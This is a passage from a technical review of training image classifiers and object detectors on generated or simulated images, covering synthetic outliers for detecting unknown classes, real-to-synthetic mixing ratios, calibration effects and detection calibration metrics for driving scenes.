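Dream-OOD leads ReAct, which needs no retraining, by only two points. The row for GOOD with the energy score alone is the fair comparison with Dream-OOD and BOOD, because the rest of GOOD's improvement comes from a combined score that also uses distances between features. To weight the two parts, Gao and colleagues compare the whole test set with held-out known images, so the detector needs many test images before it can classify any of them. A system that has to decide about one image at a time would first have to collect a batch.

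On CIFAR-100, BOOD cut FPR@95 to 0.107 and GOOD cut it to 0.195. These figures are not directly comparable because the two classifiers started from different baselines. Without outliers, BOOD's classifier had an FPR@95 of 0.802 using the energy score, while GOOD's had 0.483.

The generator also limits what a detector can learn from these methods. On the texture images, Dream-OOD and BOOD accepted more than half of the unknowns, while the nearest-neighbor detector accepted 13% without using any outliers. Gao and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion's trouble producing images with similar features.

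In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to CLIP and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A vision-language model lists what surrounds the main object, such as the bamboo around a panda, and an image-editing model gradually replaces the object with those surroundings. The CLIP-based method they built on had an FPR@95 of 0.254, and fine-tuning on these images lowered it to 0.143. On test sets of unknown classes chosen to resemble ImageNet's, it fell only from 0.747 to 0.717. AUROC on those test sets was 0.776, below the 0.79 to 0.82 of several methods that used the whole ImageNet training set.

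Near misses can also go wrong by drifting into nonsense or into another known class. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, score each candidate by how little support it has from the known images:

$$E_\varepsilon(z) = -\varepsilon \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(z,\,z_i)/\varepsilon}$$

Here $z$ is the candidate's representation, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are those of the known images, $d$ is a distance, and $\varepsilon$ controls how quickly support fades with distance. A candidate must score above a threshold while staying similar to the vector for its original class. The method then generates an image from the highest-scoring candidate. The paper reports better detection for both images and time series. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) extends training on synthetic outliers to object detectors.

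In the image classification experiments above, the images of known classes were real photographs and the outliers were generated. A network could therefore lower its loss by learning to reject anything that looks generated, which does not help when all the test images are real. The gains on real test images show that the networks learned more than this, but the shortcut may have wasted part of the training. Also training the classifier on generated images of its known classes would remove this shortcut, so it would be a natural next test for generated outliers.

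## Mixing real and generated images in different proportions

Most teams that train on generated images also have some real ones, so they must choose how much of each to use. The mixed training sets discussed so far helped mainly on sketches and artworks, but those experiments compared only one or two mixtures with real images alone. Studies that vary the proportion mostly measure accuracy, and "50% synthetic" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

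### Three ways to count the synthetic share

A network learns from small groups of images called batches and adjusts its weights after each one to reduce the loss. The synthetic share can refer to three quantities:

- **Share of the dataset:** the fraction of training images that are synthetic.
- **Share of each batch:** the fraction of places in a batch that go to synthetic images.
- **Share of the loss:** the fraction of the total weight in the loss that falls on synthetic images.

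Generated images make up the same share of the dataset, the batches and the loss weight only if training draws every image equally often and weights each one equally. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated images, so that 91% of it is generated. If half of every batch is generated, each real photograph comes up ten times as often as each generated image. If the loss on generated images is also halved, their share of the loss weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third.

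In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors with ten generated images per real one, but made each batch half real and half generated. This let them use many generated images without reducing the weight of the real ones. They define $\alpha$ as the probability that a place in the batch goes to a generated image, but recommend values closer to 0 as generated images improve, which makes sense only if $\alpha$ is the real share.

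The share of the loss that comes from generated images determines what an ideal classifier learns, but their share of the dataset still affects how often each image repeats. Trabucco and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with 16 images per batch. Each of the 128 real images appeared about 190 times, and each of the 1,280 generated images about 19 times. A network that sees the same few photographs so often may memorize them and become overconfident, whatever share of each batch is real.

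### What mixing does to confidence

A classifier that learns its training data perfectly gives each class a probability equal to that class's share of the training images near the input. In a mixed training set, some of those neighbors are real and some are generated. Let $r(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the densities of real and generated images at input $x$, and let $\lambda$ be the generated share of the loss. The fraction of the weight near $x$ that comes from generated images is

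$$w(x) = \frac{\lambda\, g(x)}{(1-\lambda)\, r(x) + \lambda\, g(x)}$$

and the learned probability of class $k$ is

$$q(k \mid x) = \bigl(1 - w(x)\bigr)\, p_{\text{real}}(k \mid x) + w(x)\, p_{\text{gen}}(k \mid x)$$

This is an average of the answers obtained from the real and the generated images separately. If the generator almost never produces anything near $x$, $w(x)$ is close to zero and the real images determine the answer. If there are no real images near $x$, the generated ones determine it.

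In the one-dimensional wolf-and-dog example, a picture at $x = 0.25$ has a true probability of 0.62 of being a dog, but a classifier trained on overly typical generated images (with a spread of 0.5) gives it 0.88. With an even mix, about 62 of every 100 training pictures near this point are real and 38 are generated. Of these, 39 real and 33 generated pictures are labeled "dog", so the classifier learns a confidence of 0.72. This is below 0.75, the midpoint between 0.62 and 0.88, because generated pictures are rarer near the boundary than real ones.

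The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of the loss. Accuracy on real photographs stays at 84% in every row.

| Generated share | Confidence at $x = 0.25$ | Mean confidence on real photographs | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

At a fixed ratio of generated to real images, confidence also depends on how training samples and weights them. With ten generated images per real one, the confidence at $x = 0.25$ is 0.84 if training draws every image equally often, 0.72 with half-and-half batches, and 0.68 if those batches also give each generated image half the loss weight of a real one.

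Adding real images does not fully make up for images the generator never produces if other generated images fall in the same region. In the husky example, one in ten real dogs looks like a wolf, and the generator never produces such dogs. A picture at $x = -1$ has a true probability of 0.82 of being a wolf. An even mix of real and generated images gives 0.93, because generated wolves make up 62% of the training pictures near that point.

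Only real images can determine the correct labels for kinds of images the generator never produces. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* shows that this gap allows a network to do well on generated images and very badly on real ones. Adding more generated images does not help, because the good and bad classifiers differ only on images outside the generator's range. The paper also proves a limit on the error for real images if neither the classifier's scores nor the true class probabilities can change abruptly between similar images. This limit depends on how likely a real image is to fall outside that range.

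The mixing formula also assumes that the network cannot distinguish real from generated images at the same $x$. Actual networks take in far more than one number as input, and they can learn to tell real and generated images apart almost perfectly. In the extreme case, no generated image lies near any real photograph, so $w(x)$ is zero for all real photographs and mixing leaves their confidence unchanged. In practice, networks carry over much of what they learn from one kind of image to the other, so the effect should lie between this extreme and the formula's prediction.

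### Image-text models trained on a mixture

The CLIP comparison by Singh and colleagues also included models trained on a random mixture of real and generated images. Each comparison used the same total number of images, so the mixture contained fewer real images than the real-only set.

| Training images | ECE, real | ECE, generated | ECE, mixed | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
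| 64 million | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 128 million | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 256 million | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 371 million | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Training on the mixture gave the lowest calibration error at every dataset size and accuracy at least as high as training on real images alone. The model trained on 128 million mixed images was slightly better calibrated than the one trained on 371 million real images, though four points less accurate. By the earlier estimate of mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE), the mixed models were three to five points less confident than the real-only ones at about the same accuracy.

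In the wolf-and-dog example, training on real images alone gave the best calibration, and the mixture's calibration fell between that of real and generated images alone. The CLIP models differ because even those trained only on real images are poorly calibrated on ImageNet. They learned from web images and captions, and the number that scales their scores comes from matching images to captions rather than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

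Disagreement between the two sources could explain why the mixture outperforms both. Suppose that, for some input, a model trained on real images assigns 0.8 to "dog" and 0.2 to "wolf", while a model trained on generated images does the reverse. Each has a confidence of 0.8, but their even average is 0.5 for each class. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the two favor different classes, which helps if both are overconfident. The formula applies only loosely to CLIP's training method, and Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

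The results also do not show which proportion is best. Singh and colleagues describe how the mixture was drawn but do not give its proportions, and the table varies the size of the training set but not the type of mixture. At detecting unknown classes, the largest mixed model fell between the other two, accepting 78% of unknown SUN scenes as known.

### Classifiers at different shares

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026, *Data Safety*) fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and a ViT) to recognize the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They varied the share of real images in the training data from 10% to 90%. The generated images came from CIFAKE, which contains 60,000 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made for the same classes. With 30% to 40% real images, the networks' F1 was close to the level reached with real images alone. F1 combines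 precision (how many of the answers for a class are right) and recall (how many members of the class the network finds).

The study does not measure calibration, so networks with nearly equal F1 could still differ in confidence. The required share of real images also depends on the generator. A second set of images, from the diffusion model EDM, resembled the real photographs much more closely, and networks trained on it alone performed nearly as well as those trained on real images.

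Mixing can also go wrong if the share of real images differs between classes. Training on CIFAKE hurt performance on frogs most, so Paxton and colleagues replaced only the frog images with real photographs. The ResNet-50's recall on real frogs then rose by 0.92, but its precision on frogs fell by 0.52, and average F1 across the ten classes fell by 0.05. The mixing formula suggests a reason. Every real photograph in this training set was a frog, so a network that could tell real from generated images would learn that anything real is probably a frog, and could be confidently wrong about real birds and cats. Using the same share of real images in every class removes this false cue.

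Generated images can replace real ones or add to them. In *CLUE* (2025), replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the real training images with ordinary generated ones left the classifier's AUROC between 0.833 and 0.840, compared with 0.838 for real images alone. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01. The study's own method, which controls the variety of generated images, did slightly better, reaching 0.853 when it replaced 20% of the real images.

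The best synthetic share can depend on whether the number of real or synthetic images is fixed. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) covers both cases, using simulated images. When the number of simulated images was fixed, accuracy was highest with 60 to 80 real images per 100 simulated ones, a synthetic share of 56% to 63%. When the number of real images was fixed, accuracy usually peaked at a lower synthetic share.

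Much higher shares of synthetic images can work for other tasks. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) compares thirty ratios of synthetic to real images for a network that counts branches on canola plants. The average counting error was 1.07 with real images alone and lowest, at 0.99, with seven synthetic images per real one. Above about 22 to one, the error was higher than with real images alone. Changing how often each branch count appeared in the synthetic images lowered the error to as little as 0.91, a larger improvement than the best ratio gave.

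### Detectors at different shares

Stein, Eker and colleagues (September 2026) ran a more complete sweep in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They wanted a detector to recognize camouflaged military vehicles but had only 360 training photographs, all of vehicles without camouflage. They used two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add camouflage such as foliage and netting to the photographs. As a simple comparison, they also covered parts of the photographs with black bars.

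Each experiment used 1,080 altered images and 360 real ones, and the researchers changed the synthetic share by repeating the real images. For a 25% synthetic share, each real photograph appeared nine times per pass through the training set, although 75% of the distinct images were synthetic. The table shows mean average precision (mAP), averaged over three runs. mAP is a standard detection score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects, placing boxes accurately and ranking correct boxes above false ones.

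| Added images | Test vehicles | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen edits | Camouflaged | 56.8 | 69.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 54.9 |
| Flux.2 edits | Camouflaged | 56.8 | 61.4 | 55.5 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Black bars | Camouflaged | 56.8 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen edits | Uncamouflaged | 86.6 | 87.7 | 85.2 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| Flux.2 edits | Uncamouflaged | 86.6 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 75.9 | 28.4 |

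The gains were largest with 25% edited images and mostly faded once the share passed 25% to 50%. The exception was multi-spectral camouflage, a specialized military type that Qwen rendered poorly. After Stein and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, a 50% share gave the best result on this type, 79.8 compared with 75.4 with no edited images. That test has only 69 images, and the same setting did worse than a 25% share on camouflaged vehicles overall.

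The real training photographs contained no camouflage, so the detector could learn about it only from the edited images. The share of edited images affected the results, even though under the mixing formula it should hardly matter in a region with no real images. The share probably mattered because the edited images also taught the detector features that real photographs lack. Stein and colleagues attribute the poor results with 100% edited images to such editing artifacts. Removing the roughly 10% of edited images with visible faults made no consistent difference.

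Trabucco and colleagues' detectors kept improving as the number of generated images rose to ten per real one. This is compatible with Stein and colleagues' result, because Trabucco and colleagues kept generated images at half of each batch and added more distinct ones, while Stein and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed how often training used them. Together the two studies suggest generating many images but limiting their share of each batch. The comparison is weakened, however, because Trabucco and colleagues' best images followed captions and outlines from real photographs that the detector never trained on, so each additional image also added some new real-world information.

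*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less favorable result. The study used 86 real photographs to train a small detector for a camera on a recycling bin. Adding synthetic images equal to 25% of the number of real ones, or about 20% of the combined dataset, lowered mAP from 0.691 to 0.633 on a 0-to-1 scale, averaged over four runs. In single runs, mAP was 0.365 with as many added images as real ones and 0.567 with twice as many.

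This study is weak evidence about generated images. The added pictures were pasted or altered versions of about 100 objects, and the researchers found no record of how the originals were made. The test set had only 31 photographs. The study does usefully compare two kinds of added image in nearly equal numbers. Adding 97 pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds gave an mAP of 0.680, while adding 100 pictures of objects pasted into new scenes gave 0.560, so the type of image mattered more than the small difference in share.

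None of these detection studies measured calibration, and mAP is not a substitute because, like AUROC, it depends on the order of the confidences rather than their values.

### A calibration sweep from language models

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured calibration at different shares of generated data, but for language models rather than vision models. They fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on school math problems, using its own unfiltered output for 30% of the training data. After the first round, ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy hardly moved, from 24.1% to 23.8%. After the second, ECE was 0.21 and accuracy 21.3%. They conclude that worsening calibration gives early warning of falling accuracy. However, other tables in the paper give the accuracy after the first round as 19.3%, which would mean that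 calibration and accuracy worsened together, so the early-warning claim is unsettled even for language models.

### When content matters more than the share

Two sets of generated images can have opposite effects on calibration even when they are the same size. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) compares two ways of adding unusual combinations of medical findings to a training set. The new method, CARPA, edits a real X-ray to add, remove or change findings while keeping the patient's anatomy. The older method, CoRPA, changes the findings in the written report and generates a whole new X-ray from it, so the ribs and lungs may look different.

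The researchers first trained seven networks on real X-rays. They then trained only each network's final layer for five more epochs, using 80% of the 10,000 images they took from each method. All tests used the same 4,008 real X-rays. The table gives ECE, averaged over the possible diagnoses.

| Network | Before | After CARPA images | After CoRPA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.139 |
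| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.173 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.187 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.168 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.194 |

CARPA's images lowered ECE in six of the seven networks, and CoRPA's raised it in all seven. The changes after CARPA were small, between 0.006 and 0.014, except for a drop of 0.031 in ResNet-50. The increases after CoRPA ranged from 0.051 to 0.154.

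Wrong labels probably explain part of the difference. Rafferty and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each image to check whether it showed the intended findings. The overlap between the intended and described findings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.61 for CARPA and 0.17 for CoRPA. Two radiologists who reviewed samples fully agreed with the listed findings for about 60% of CARPA images and about half of CoRPA images. The gap between the methods was smaller in the radiologists' review, and many CARPA labels were also doubtful.

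In this experiment, the networks learned their features from real X-rays, and the generated images only changed how the final layer turned those features into probabilities. The experiment did not mix real and generated images in the same batch. SynCLR does the reverse, learning features from generated images and fitting the final layer on real ones.

The first stage of training may also explain some of CARPA's improvement. Rafferty and colleagues gave extra weight to X-rays that showed rare diagnoses, which tends to push predicted risks too high. They do not mention using these weights in the second stage, so further training could have lowered the risks whatever the images showed. Adjusting the final layer in the same way on 8,000 real X-rays would separate this effect from the benefit of CARPA's images.

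## Object detectors trained on simulated and generated driving scenes

The calibration results for detectors trained on video game images date from 2021 and 2023. Since at least 2023, researchers have also used driving world models to produce training scenes, but their main results concern accuracy.

### What a detector's confidence refers to

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the labeled box around a real object enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the usual minimum is 0.5. If a predicted box is the right size but is shifted sideways by 30% of its width, the IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, and the box is correct. At 40%, the IoU is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, and the box is wrong.

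Precision is the share of boxes that are correct. In a calibrated detector, eight in ten boxes with a confidence of 0.8 have the right class and enough overlap. Detection ECE (D-ECE) is the ordinary calibration error with precision in place of accuracy. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, write it as

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|I(n)|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(n) - \text{conf}(n)\bigr|$$

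Here $I(n)$ is the set of boxes in bin $n$, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the total number of boxes, and $\text{prec}(n)$ and $\text{conf}(n)$ are the precision and mean confidence in the bin. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 cars and a detector draws 70 boxes:

| Confidence | Boxes | Correct | Precision | Gap | Gap × share of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
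| 0.40 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.029 |

The D-ECE is 0.10. The detector is overconfident about the first group of boxes and underconfident about the second.

### What D-ECE leaves out

The detector in the example found 50 of the 100 cars. The 50 it missed have no effect on its D-ECE, because a missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score. If the detector drew half as many boxes in each group, with half as many correct, it would find only 25 cars and its D-ECE would still be 0.10. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limit in *Cal-DETR*. A classifier's ECE does not have this limit, because the classifier gives an answer for every test image.

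D-ECE also depends on how many low-confidence boxes the calculation includes. Suppose the same detector draws another 280 boxes with a confidence of 0.05, and 14 of them are correct. Those boxes are perfectly calibrated and make up four fifths of the total, so D-ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02, even though the 70 boxes that a car would act on are unchanged. Two studies that use different confidence cutoffs can therefore report very different figures for the same detector.

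The IoU minimum is also a problem because D-ECE counts a box with an IoU of 0.51 as correct and one with 0.49 as wrong. A calibrated confidence of 0.9 therefore does not measure how well the box fits, which matters when a planner has to steer around a parked truck.

Pathiraja and colleagues found that calibration error tends to grow toward the edges of the image. If a detector is overconfident at the edges and underconfident in the middle, the errors can cancel when boxes are binned by confidence alone. Their version of D-ECE therefore bins boxes by confidence, horizontal and vertical position, width and height. Ten bins for each of these five quantities would make 100,000 bins, and most would hold few boxes or none. Munir and colleagues bin by confidence alone in *Cal-DETR*, so the figures in the two papers are not directly comparable.

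### From Grand Theft Auto V to Cityscapes

Sim10k is a set of 10,000 street images that Johnson-Roberson and colleagues recorded from Grand Theft Auto V, with boxes around the cars. The standard real-world test for detectors trained on it uses Cityscapes, a collection of city street photographs with 2,975 training and 500 validation images.

Munir, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, trained one FCOS detector on Sim10k and another on Cityscapes, then tested both on Cityscapes. FCOS predicts a class and a box at each position on a grid. The researchers used ten confidence bins and a minimum IoU of 0.5, so their measure is effectively D-ECE, though they don't call it that.

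| Training images | Calibration error on Cityscapes | Average precision on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Sim10k | 0.25 | 38.0 |
| Cityscapes | 0.10 | 69.7 |

The detector trained on game images had two and a half times the calibration error of the other detector and little more than half its average precision. Average precision was computed for cars only, at a minimum IoU of 0.5.

The same study shows that the Sim10k detector's confidence was a poor guide to which of its predictions were correct. The researchers tried to improve the detector with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions on unlabeled real images, reused as training labels. Choosing the most confident predictions raised average precision from 38.0 to 43.2. They then ran each image through the detector ten times, randomly switching off part of the network each time, and kept only objects that appeared in at least half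 of the runs with a high average confidence. This raised average precision to 49.5.

### MCCL and Cal-DETR

Two methods from 2023 try to improve calibration while the detector trains. One of them, Pathiraja and colleagues' MCCL, runs the detector's last layers several times with parts switched off. If the predicted boxes vary by an amount $u$ between runs, MCCL sets the box's certainty to $1 - \tanh(u)$, which is 1 when all runs agree and approaches 0 as they diverge. One added loss term penalizes any difference between this certainty and the box's actual IoU. A second term averages confidence and certainty for each class over a batch and penalizes any difference from how often the class actually occurs.

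Cal-DETR applies to DETR-type detectors, which use a fixed set of "queries", each used to find one object, and refine their predictions over several layers. Munir and colleagues measure how much each class score varies from layer to layer and shrink the scores that vary most. During training, they also blend each object's scores with the average over all detected objects, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, and soften the labels to match.

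The next table gives results for detectors trained on Sim10k alone. Neither method uses real images in this test. D-ECE is in percent. The test used daylight scenes from BDD100K, another collection of real driving images.

| Detector and method | Test images | D-ECE before | D-ECE after | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, MCCL | Sim10k | 12.9 | 11.2 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
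| FCOS, MCCL | Cityscapes | 9.5 | 6.6 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Deformable DETR, MCCL | Sim10k | 7.5 | 6.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Deformable DETR, MCCL | Cityscapes | 7.3 | 6.8 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR | Sim10k | 10.3 | 6.2 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR | BDD100K | 7.3 | 6.3 | 46.6 | 46.5 |

Both methods lowered D-ECE in every test and hardly changed average precision. On real images, D-ECE fell by about three points for FCOS and by one point or less for Deformable DETR. The drop for Deformable DETR is small compared with the difference between the papers, which report starting D-ECEs of 7.5 and 10.3 for the same kind of detector trained and tested on Sim10k.

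In all three pairs, the untreated detector had a lower D-ECE on real streets than on game images, although its average precision was about half as high. The lower D-ECE does not show that these detectors are more trustworthy on real streets, because the metric leaves out cars the detector misses, and extra weak boxes can dilute the error from the other detections.

The 2021 and 2023 results also conflict. In the 2023 study, Pathiraja and colleagues' FCOS detector had a D-ECE of 9.4% on Cityscapes when trained on Cityscapes and 9.5% when trained on Sim10k, so training on game images made almost no difference. The corresponding figures in the 2021 study were 0.10 and 0.25, so the two studies differ mainly on the detector trained on game images. Different rules for which boxes to count, different binning or different training could explain the gap. Whether game images worsen a detector's calibration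 on real streets is therefore less certain than the 2021 figures suggest.

Calibration methods developed for classifiers did badly in both 2023 papers. On Cityscapes, two such training losses raised the D-ECE of the Sim10k-trained FCOS from 9.5 to 11.1 (MDCA) and 10.6 (AvUC), and lowered its average precision by more than five points. Temperature scaling also raised D-ECE. For Deformable DETR, it rose from 10.3 to 15.7 on Sim10k and from 7.3 to 10.5 on BDD100K. For FCOS on Cityscapes, it rose to either 14.7 or 24.0; the correct value is unclear because the last columns of that row in the results seem to be in the wrong order.

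The way detectors compute confidence may be part of the reason. Many of them turn each class score into a probability separately, so a score of zero becomes 0.5. Dividing all scores by two then pulls every confidence toward 0.5, which lowers 0.95 to 0.81 but raises 0.30 to 0.40. No single divisor can therefore correct a detector that is overconfident about boxes at both levels. Pathiraja and colleagues similarly suggest that one divisor is unlikely to suit all the separate grids on which FCOS makes its predictions.

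### Generated scenes with no real images

The Sim10k detectors learned from a game engine's images and labels. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used text-to-image models instead, in a side experiment on everyday scenes. A detector trained on real images had an average precision of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for one trained on images from a 2022 generator and 3.1 for one trained on images from a 2025 generator. The newer generator also did worse than the older one in the study's tests with classifiers. Mistakes in the SAM3 labels may explain part of the loss in precision.

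Driving world models avoid some of these problems. They start from a known layout of lanes and vehicles, and the studies below all use their output to supplement real images rather than replace them.

### Gains from Cosmos-Drive-Dreams

For Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, Ren and colleagues used the layouts of real driving clips to generate seven versions of each clip with different weather or lighting, such as snow, fog and night. They trained a camera-based 3D detector for 12 epochs. The table gives its average precision for vehicles on a 0-to-1 scale, using a variant of the metric that allows some error in distance.

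| Real training clips | Real only | Plus half as many generated | Plus equally many generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from Nvidia's own dataset | 0.299 | 0.332 | 0.337 |
| 20,000 from Nvidia's own dataset | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.489 |
| 2,000 from Nvidia's own dataset, six cameras | 0.333 | 0.345 | 0.335 |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.627 |

Generated clips helped in every row, but doubling their number removed most of the gain in the last two. With 2,000 real clips, the gain was larger in fog (0.265 to 0.308) than overall, which fits the purpose of the weather prompts.

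Every run had the same number of epochs, so the runs with more clips apparently had more training steps. The detection comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the generated clips from that of longer training. The same paper's lane detection test comes closer to doing so. There the researchers also tried adding an equal number of clips altered with Albumentations, software that imitates rain, fog and darkness by changing the pixels of real images. The lane detector's F1 score was 0.532 with real clips alone, 0.546 with the altered clips added and 0.566 with the generated clips added, so about two fifths of the improvement was available without a generator.

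In another experiment, Ren and colleagues added 420,000 generated clips to 1,000 real clips with hand-drawn boxes. This raised average precision by 14.5 points, about as much as using 9.3 times as many hand-labeled clips would. The layouts came from 52,000 other real recordings with automatic labels, so the generated clips also added many real traffic layouts to the training set. Ren and colleagues compared the result with training on hand-labeled clips alone, but training on the 52,000 original recordings would be the natural comparison for judging what the generator itself added.

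### Doubling the training time

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because detectors were usually trained on generated scenes and then on real ones, for twice as many epochs as the baseline trained only on real scenes. When they gave the baseline the same number of epochs on the nuScenes dataset, which has 28,130 real training samples, its mAP rose from 34.5 to 38.4. Detectors trained with data from five earlier world models scored between 35.4 and 38.1, so none beat the baseline that was trained for longer on real images.

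Some of those five figures are weak evidence. One covers only cars, trucks and buses, and two are paired with a much lower score on the benchmark's combined measure, which suggests that a different detector was used. Panacea and SubjectDrive, the two most comparable world models, gave 37.1 and 38.1.

Zeng and colleagues' own system, Dream4Drive, does better because it changes what is in the scene, while earlier systems mostly repainted existing layouts. It places a 3D model of an object, such as a truck or a traffic cone, at a chosen position in a real video, and a world model then redraws the video so that the object's lighting and shadows look right. The researchers made only 420 samples, from seven scenes, ten kinds of object and six frames each. The next table gives mAP at a higher image resolution. "Pasted" means they inserted the 3D models without redrawing the scene.

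| Training time | Real only | Plus 420 pasted samples | Plus 420 Dream4Drive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

At standard training time, most of the gain comes from the new objects, and realistic redrawing adds little. After triple training time, pasting gives no gain, but Dream4Drive still raises mAP by 1.4 points. This gain is probably real, because choosing different scenes for the inserted objects changed mAP by at most 0.2. The result at the lower resolution is much less convincing, since the advantage after double training time was only 0.3 points (38.7 against 38.4). Using 35 scenes instead of seven lowered mAP by about one point at each training time.

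These results weaken the case for Cosmos-Drive-Dreams but do not refute it, because Zeng and colleagues did not test that system and its gains persisted with 20,000 real clips. A comparison with a model trained only on real clips for twice as many epochs would show how much of the gain remains.

### A rural-road dataset from Unreal Engine

For *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) built simulated villages and market streets in Unreal Engine, a game engine, and filled them with objects that are rare in standard driving datasets, such as electric tricycles and roadside stalls. They trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images combined with 0, 2,100 and 4,200 simulated ones. Adding 2,100 simulated images worked best, and the detector YOLO11m reached the top mAP, 0.758 on a 0-to-1 scale, with that mix. With 4,200, the mismatch between simulated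 and real images offset the benefit of the extra data.

Zhu and colleagues held the number of real images constant and tested all detectors on the same 517 real photographs. Training sets that were one third simulated beat those with none and those with one half, but with only three ratios tested, the best share could be anywhere nearby. Stein and colleagues, who edited photographs of military vehicles, also found smaller shares safer. The test photographs in Zhu and colleagues' study came from the same 145 minutes of smartphone video as the training photographs, recorded in one county in one month, so the results are weak evidence of performance on roads elsewhere. The study also split each mixed set 7 to 3 into training and validation images, so any setting chosen on the validation images partly reflects performance on simulated ones.

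### A rare truck

World models are most attractive for objects that rarely appear in real recordings. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *M4World* with trucks that carry trees. They first adapted their world model by training a small set of extra weights on an even mix of clips showing the truck and ordinary driving clips. A 3D box controls each object's position, and a picture and a text description control its appearance, so the researchers could place the truck wherever they wanted. They then added 500 generated clips to 50,000 real ones.

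Recall, the share of these trucks that the detector found, rose from 1.0% to 69.7%. The mAP on the regular test set stayed about the same (66.7 and 66.8). The extra clips were only 1% of the training set, so longer training cannot explain the result. However, the main comparison does not separate the effect of the generated clips from that of showing the few real clips more often.

### Recall and confidence for a planner

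Neither Ren and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues report any measure of calibration. The rural-road study and *M4World* also report mainly mAP and recall. Recall is no better than mAP as a substitute for calibration, because it depends only on how many real objects have a matching box.

Suppose a test contains 100 tree-carrying trucks and two detectors each find 70 of them, a recall of 70%. The first gives all 70 boxes a confidence of 0.3 and draws no false ones. Its precision is 1.0, so it is underconfident, and a planner that ignores boxes below 0.5 would react to none of the trucks. The second gives its 70 correct boxes a confidence of 0.95, but it also draws 70 boxes with the same confidence around ordinary trucks parked in front of trees. Its precision is 0.5, so it is overconfident, and the planner would react to those 70 ordinary trucks as if they were carrying trees.

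The threshold itself depends on calibration. Let $C_b$ be the cost of braking for nothing and $C_h$ the cost of not braking for a real object. Braking is the better choice when the probability $p$ that the object is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_h}$$

If failing to brake for a real object is 19 times as bad as braking for a false detection, the planner should brake whenever the probability $p$ that a detection is correct exceeds 0.05. This rule only works if the detector's confidence is close to $p$. If a detector reports 0.04 for boxes that are correct 40% of the time, the planner would drive on when it should brake.

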